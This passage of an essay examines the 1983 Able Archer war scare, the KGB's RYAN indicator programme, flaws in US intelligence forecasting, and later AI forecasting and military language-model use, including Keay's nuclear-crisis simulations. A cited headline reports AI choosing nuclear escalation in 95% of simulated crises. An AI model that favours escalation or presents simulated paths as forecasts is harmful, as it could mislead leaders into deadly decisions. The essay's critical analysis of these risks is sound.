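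From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness, through several stages, to a general alert. Earlier in the year, Moscow had warned its officers that the West might disguise a real attack as an exercise.

Soviet forces reacted much more strongly than they had to earlier exercises, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders suspended almost all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The KGB asked its stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. The alert apparently ended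 with the exercise.

The board concluded that the Soviet leadership had genuinely feared an American attack, and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It was less sure how strong this fear was. American intelligence agencies had not detected the large-scale mobilisation that most analysts expected before a Soviet attack, although the board doubted that the agencies would have seen all the preparations.

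Documents released later support the claim that the fear was real. The National Security Archive (2018) published Andropov's 1981 speeches and a Soviet military journal article that admitted NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert during Able Archer. The archive found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch nuclear weapons, but it rejects the view that 1983 was a "non crisis".

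Others consider the danger smaller. In 1997 Fischer judged that Soviet fears were genuine but exaggerated, and he saw no superpower confrontation in 1983 that was likely to become a full-scale nuclear war. In his later essay on the East German documents, he also cites a May 1983 Politburo meeting at which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason and that their allies opposed a first strike.

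Historians have read the same remarks by Andropov in opposite ways. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive treats these remarks as an ominous sign that Andropov thought an attack was possible. Fischer uses them to show that Andropov was calmer in private than in his public speeches.

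These private remarks are better evidence of what leaders believed than public speeches, but neither dates from the days of Able Archer. Schaefer and colleagues had no RYAN report from that November either. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that some Soviet leaders and commanders were afraid, but weak on how close anyone came to ordering an attack. Even if the chance of war had risen 50-fold for a week, from one in 10,000 to one in 200, historians would still be very unlikely to find a launch order.

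RYAN's own effect on the danger is harder to isolate. The programme regularly gave worried leaders more reasons to worry and made Soviet forces more likely to misread an exercise. But Schaefer suggests that, by increasing Soviet anxiety, RYAN also contributed to Moscow's turn towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev.

The KGB's RYAN programme continued until at least April 1989, long after Gorbachev had improved relations with the United States. Its 1987 reports on NATO's Able Archer exercise correctly described it as simulating a change from peace to war. Another report that year on signs of a surprise nuclear attack included NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed RYAN as regular confirmation that nobody planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Whether an indicator system produced alarming or reassuring reports could apparently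 depend on how frightened leaders already were.

### The American forecast

While the KGB was exaggerating the danger of an American attack, American analysts were confident that Soviet leaders did not fear one. In an official estimate in May 1984, they wrote, "We believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they used nearly the same words in a second estimate in August. In both, they treated Soviet warnings of war as propaganda intended to turn Western voters against new American missiles and President Reagan's policies.

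The analysts admitted in the May estimate that they had too little information about what Soviet leaders were currently thinking. They also acknowledged, deep in the text, that the warnings might reflect real fear. The main conclusions left out both qualifications.

Analysts also considered each Soviet action separately and found an ordinary explanation for it. This can be as misleading as adding up harmless signs. Suppose each of six unusual actions has an even chance of being seen in a normal year. If they are independent, the chance of seeing all six is about 1.6%. They may not be independent, since a single cause such as a large exercise could produce several of them, but analysts then need to show that the same ordinary cause explains them all.

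CIA director William Casey pointed out in a June 1984 memorandum to Reagan that many of the Soviet actions were expensive. The army, for example, had stopped lending trucks for the harvest and had kept conscripts in service longer. In bargaining theory, such actions are more informative signals than speeches. Casey still did not decide whether Moscow was preparing for a crisis or mainly trying to influence events in the United States.

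Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear attack, because he knew the idea was absurd. The board warned that American analysts were also prone to this kind of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. The KGB made the same mistake when it looked for Soviet-style war preparations in the West.

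American analysts also did not systematically compare Soviet behaviour with secret American operations that might have provoked it. In April 1983, for instance, American naval aircraft probably flew over Soviet-controlled islands north of Japan while practising bombing runs (the National Security Archive published the diplomatic correspondence). An analyst who did not know about such flights might see the Soviet response as unprovoked, and could not warn commanders about what another flight might provoke.

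### Rival explanations and the cost of error

In December 1983 a CIA review panel criticised earlier intelligence failures for "single-outcome forecasting", or predicting one result and giving little attention to the alternatives. The board found the same problem in the 1984 estimates. It recommended that, on questions critical to national survival, analysts set out every major explanation of the evidence, then estimate how likely each one is and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

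The board suggested three explanations for Soviet behaviour in 1984. The numbers below are invented, with harm measured on a scale where 100 is very severe.

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow wanted to slow the American military build-up through propaganda | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Soviet leaders exaggerated the threat because of a power struggle or a weak economy | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
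| Soviet leaders really feared a first strike | 20% | 100 | 20 |

A forecaster who had to choose one explanation would choose propaganda. But the government should pay most attention to genuine fear, the least likely explanation, because ignoring the fear could provoke a war if it is real. This reasoning would have supported changing NATO exercises even if most analysts were right to suspect propaganda.

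A weakness of the method is that its table leaves out the harm a precaution can do if the feared explanation is false. Soviet leaders could have used the same calculation to justify the KGB's RYAN program, since even a very small chance of a surprise nuclear attack would have outweighed almost everything else. Postponing a NATO exercise would probably have done little harm, but moving Soviet nuclear weapons to their aircraft could have frightened NATO into raising its own readiness.

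Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, may have prevented such an exchange during Able Archer. He learned that some Soviet air units had gone on alert and recommended that American forces not respond. The board called his advice lucky but poorly informed, because nobody had told him how worried Soviet leaders might be. An accurate warning that Soviet aircraft were on alert, without an explanation of why, could have led a more nervous officer to make the crisis worse.

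The board thought rough odds such as "two to one" would be enough, and it did not want analysts to write vague reports or tell policymakers what to do. Such odds would still have been guesses in 1984. The main benefit would have been that analysts had to state how likely they thought it was that Soviet fear was genuine, so a president could ask whether a one-in-five chance was small enough to ignore.

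### Forecasting attacks and unrest

Later systems had faster computers and far more data, but most were built for a different task. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2007, used news reports and statistical models to forecast events such as rebellions, insurgencies and international crises, country by country. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that the team led by the defence company Lockheed Martin had achieved more than 80% accuracy in tests on past years.

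That figure came from the programme itself and is hard to interpret without the base rate of each event. Even a very good forecast that a country was about to enter a crisis would not show which move by its rival would lead to war.

American intelligence officers in Afghanistan used the Raven Sentry system to predict insurgent attacks on towns and district centres from clues such as the weather, the date, news reports and social media activity. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff there, wrote in 2024 that the system had reached about 70% accuracy by late 2020. He thought it was about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster. Its use ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

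Afghanistan was unusually well suited to this kind of forecasting because insurgents attacked often and the developers could soon check each prediction. Accuracy was still hard to measure, because if a warning led the army to reinforce a town and the insurgents stayed away, a correct forecast would look like a false alarm. Spahr's figure is also an insider's assessment, not an independent test.

U.S. Northern Command began running the Global Information Dominance Experiments in 2020 to give commanders earlier warning of moves by major powers. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, said in 2021 that AI could find changes in satellite images and other data, such as an unusual number of cars in a parking lot, days before an event. He did not give a false-alarm rate.

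The KGB also counted parked cars, but it relied on people to notice and report them. Software can check thousands of sites every day and compare each with its own past, so it should be much better at recognising what is normal. But it still cannot determine from the cars alone whether officers have come in to plan an attack, prepare for one by the other side, or attend a social event.

In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that China's foreign ministry was using an early version of a Chinese Academy of Sciences platform that assessed political risks to Chinese projects abroad. The researchers hoped that such systems would eventually help diplomats choose strategies. The report shows that China was interested in machine advice, but no accuracy figure was published for the platform, so it is unclear whether the advice was good.

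These systems might have helped Arvia's staff with parts of their decision about Belmark's radar. ICEWS could have estimated the general risk of a crisis, and image analysis could have shown Belmark's missiles leaving their base. Neither would have revealed whether Belmark's leaders would consider the loss of the radar a reason for war.

### Language models in the Iran war

By 2026 the American military was using a commercial language model in a real war. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* says that most parts of the military were using Anthropic's Claude every day, together with Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing intelligence and finding targets. It also says the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

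Military sources told The Washington Post that, in the war with Iran, AI had turned planning that once took weeks into "real-time operations" and had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Computer Weekly says that the tool made the attacks possible, but offers no evidence that the United States could not have attacked without it. The military sources had reasons to present the technology as a success, and their comments include no measure of how often its suggestions were wrong.

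A government can choose targets quickly and well and still misjudge how its rival will respond. American officials reportedly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, even though the armed forces had planned for it. No public report shows whether anyone asked Claude about the strait, or what it answered.

Better targeting can also make such a misjudgement more dangerous. If AI helps an attacker destroy more of its rival's weapons before the rival can use them, it increases the advantage of striking first and so weakens crisis stability. AI's speed could instead give leaders more time to think, but only if they use the hours saved for discussion rather than to attack sooner.

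Speed can also lead officials to drop checks. Computer Weekly cites another Washington Post report, about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to identify people as possible targets in Gaza. Two sources said that the military had previously required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it dropped this rule at the start of the war. If they are right, commanders, rather than the software, removed the human check at a time when they wanted many targets quickly.

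### Should AI advise on nuclear crises?

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, guest contributor Leo Keay argues that AI should help leaders explore how a crisis might develop, not predict how it will end. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. He then runs scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under different conditions.

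In Keay's simulations, the first use of nuclear weapons usually came when a state was about to lose a regional conventional war, not when its survival was at stake. The nuclear attacks were mostly limited, and few of the wars ended in a clear victory. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people and from his political and military analysis.

He treats this agreement as support for the AI's findings, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the model had received material from wargames and language models learn from many of the same books and articles that experts read. If those sources contain the same mistake about when leaders use nuclear weapons, the model and the experts could both repeat it.

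Keay's approach would be most useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked. Exploring many paths could produce the list of explanations that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted, perhaps a longer one than a committee would write. In 1984 a model might have produced the explanation that Soviet forces were going on alert because they feared an attack. But, as with wargames, how often a path appears does not show how likely it is. Keay expects AI to examine millions of scenarios, so an official could find one to support almost any policy.

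Exploration may be hard to keep separate from prediction in practice. Keay says his goal is not to predict, but he also concludes that a limited nuclear war could be dangerous without necessarily being suicidal. A president who heard this during a crisis would probably take it as a forecast. It could embolden a government that had been holding back, especially if nobody explained that it came partly from simulated decisions.

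Critics of military AI worry about haste and false certainty. Computer Weekly argues that human disagreement and bureaucracy usually slow down the use of force, and that automation can remove these obstacles. It also reports that software engineer Laura Nolan told members of the House of Lords in 2023 that a machine could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, because it could not know the attack's expected strategic value. Her argument concerned autonomous weapons, but a system that advises on escalation faces a similar difficulty, since the value of a strike depends on how the rival responds.

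VRYAN supports some of these worries. The KGB condensed thousands of uncertain judgements into one number, and its leaders had no good way to check it. Unlike VRYAN, language models can produce explanations and alternatives. But their output can also vary when the same question is repeated, as it often did in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. An official who sees only one fluent answer may know as little about the uncertainty as a Politburo member who saw the number 45.

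Refusing to use AI would not remove overconfidence either. The American analysts of 1984 reached their confident conclusions without a computer model, as did the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey. Keay argues that relying only on a few historical crises and wargames is a risk. This is a good reason to test AI advice alongside human advice, but not to assume the AI advice will be better.

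Political commitments have focused on who makes the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keay also wants human judgement to remain central. Computer Weekly reports that on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Anthropic set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, including bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

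All three positions would allow an official to ask a language model whether a rival will tolerate an attack. The KGB would have met the standard Biden and Xi set, because VRYAN never controlled a weapon and Soviet leaders made all the decisions. Rules for advisory systems would have to cover what happens before the decision. They could require officials to say where a forecast came from, show leaders at least one serious alternative, and keep a record of the system's earlier mistakes. Under the first rule, KGB leaders would have known in March 1984 that a warning "of strategic importance" came from a newspaper.
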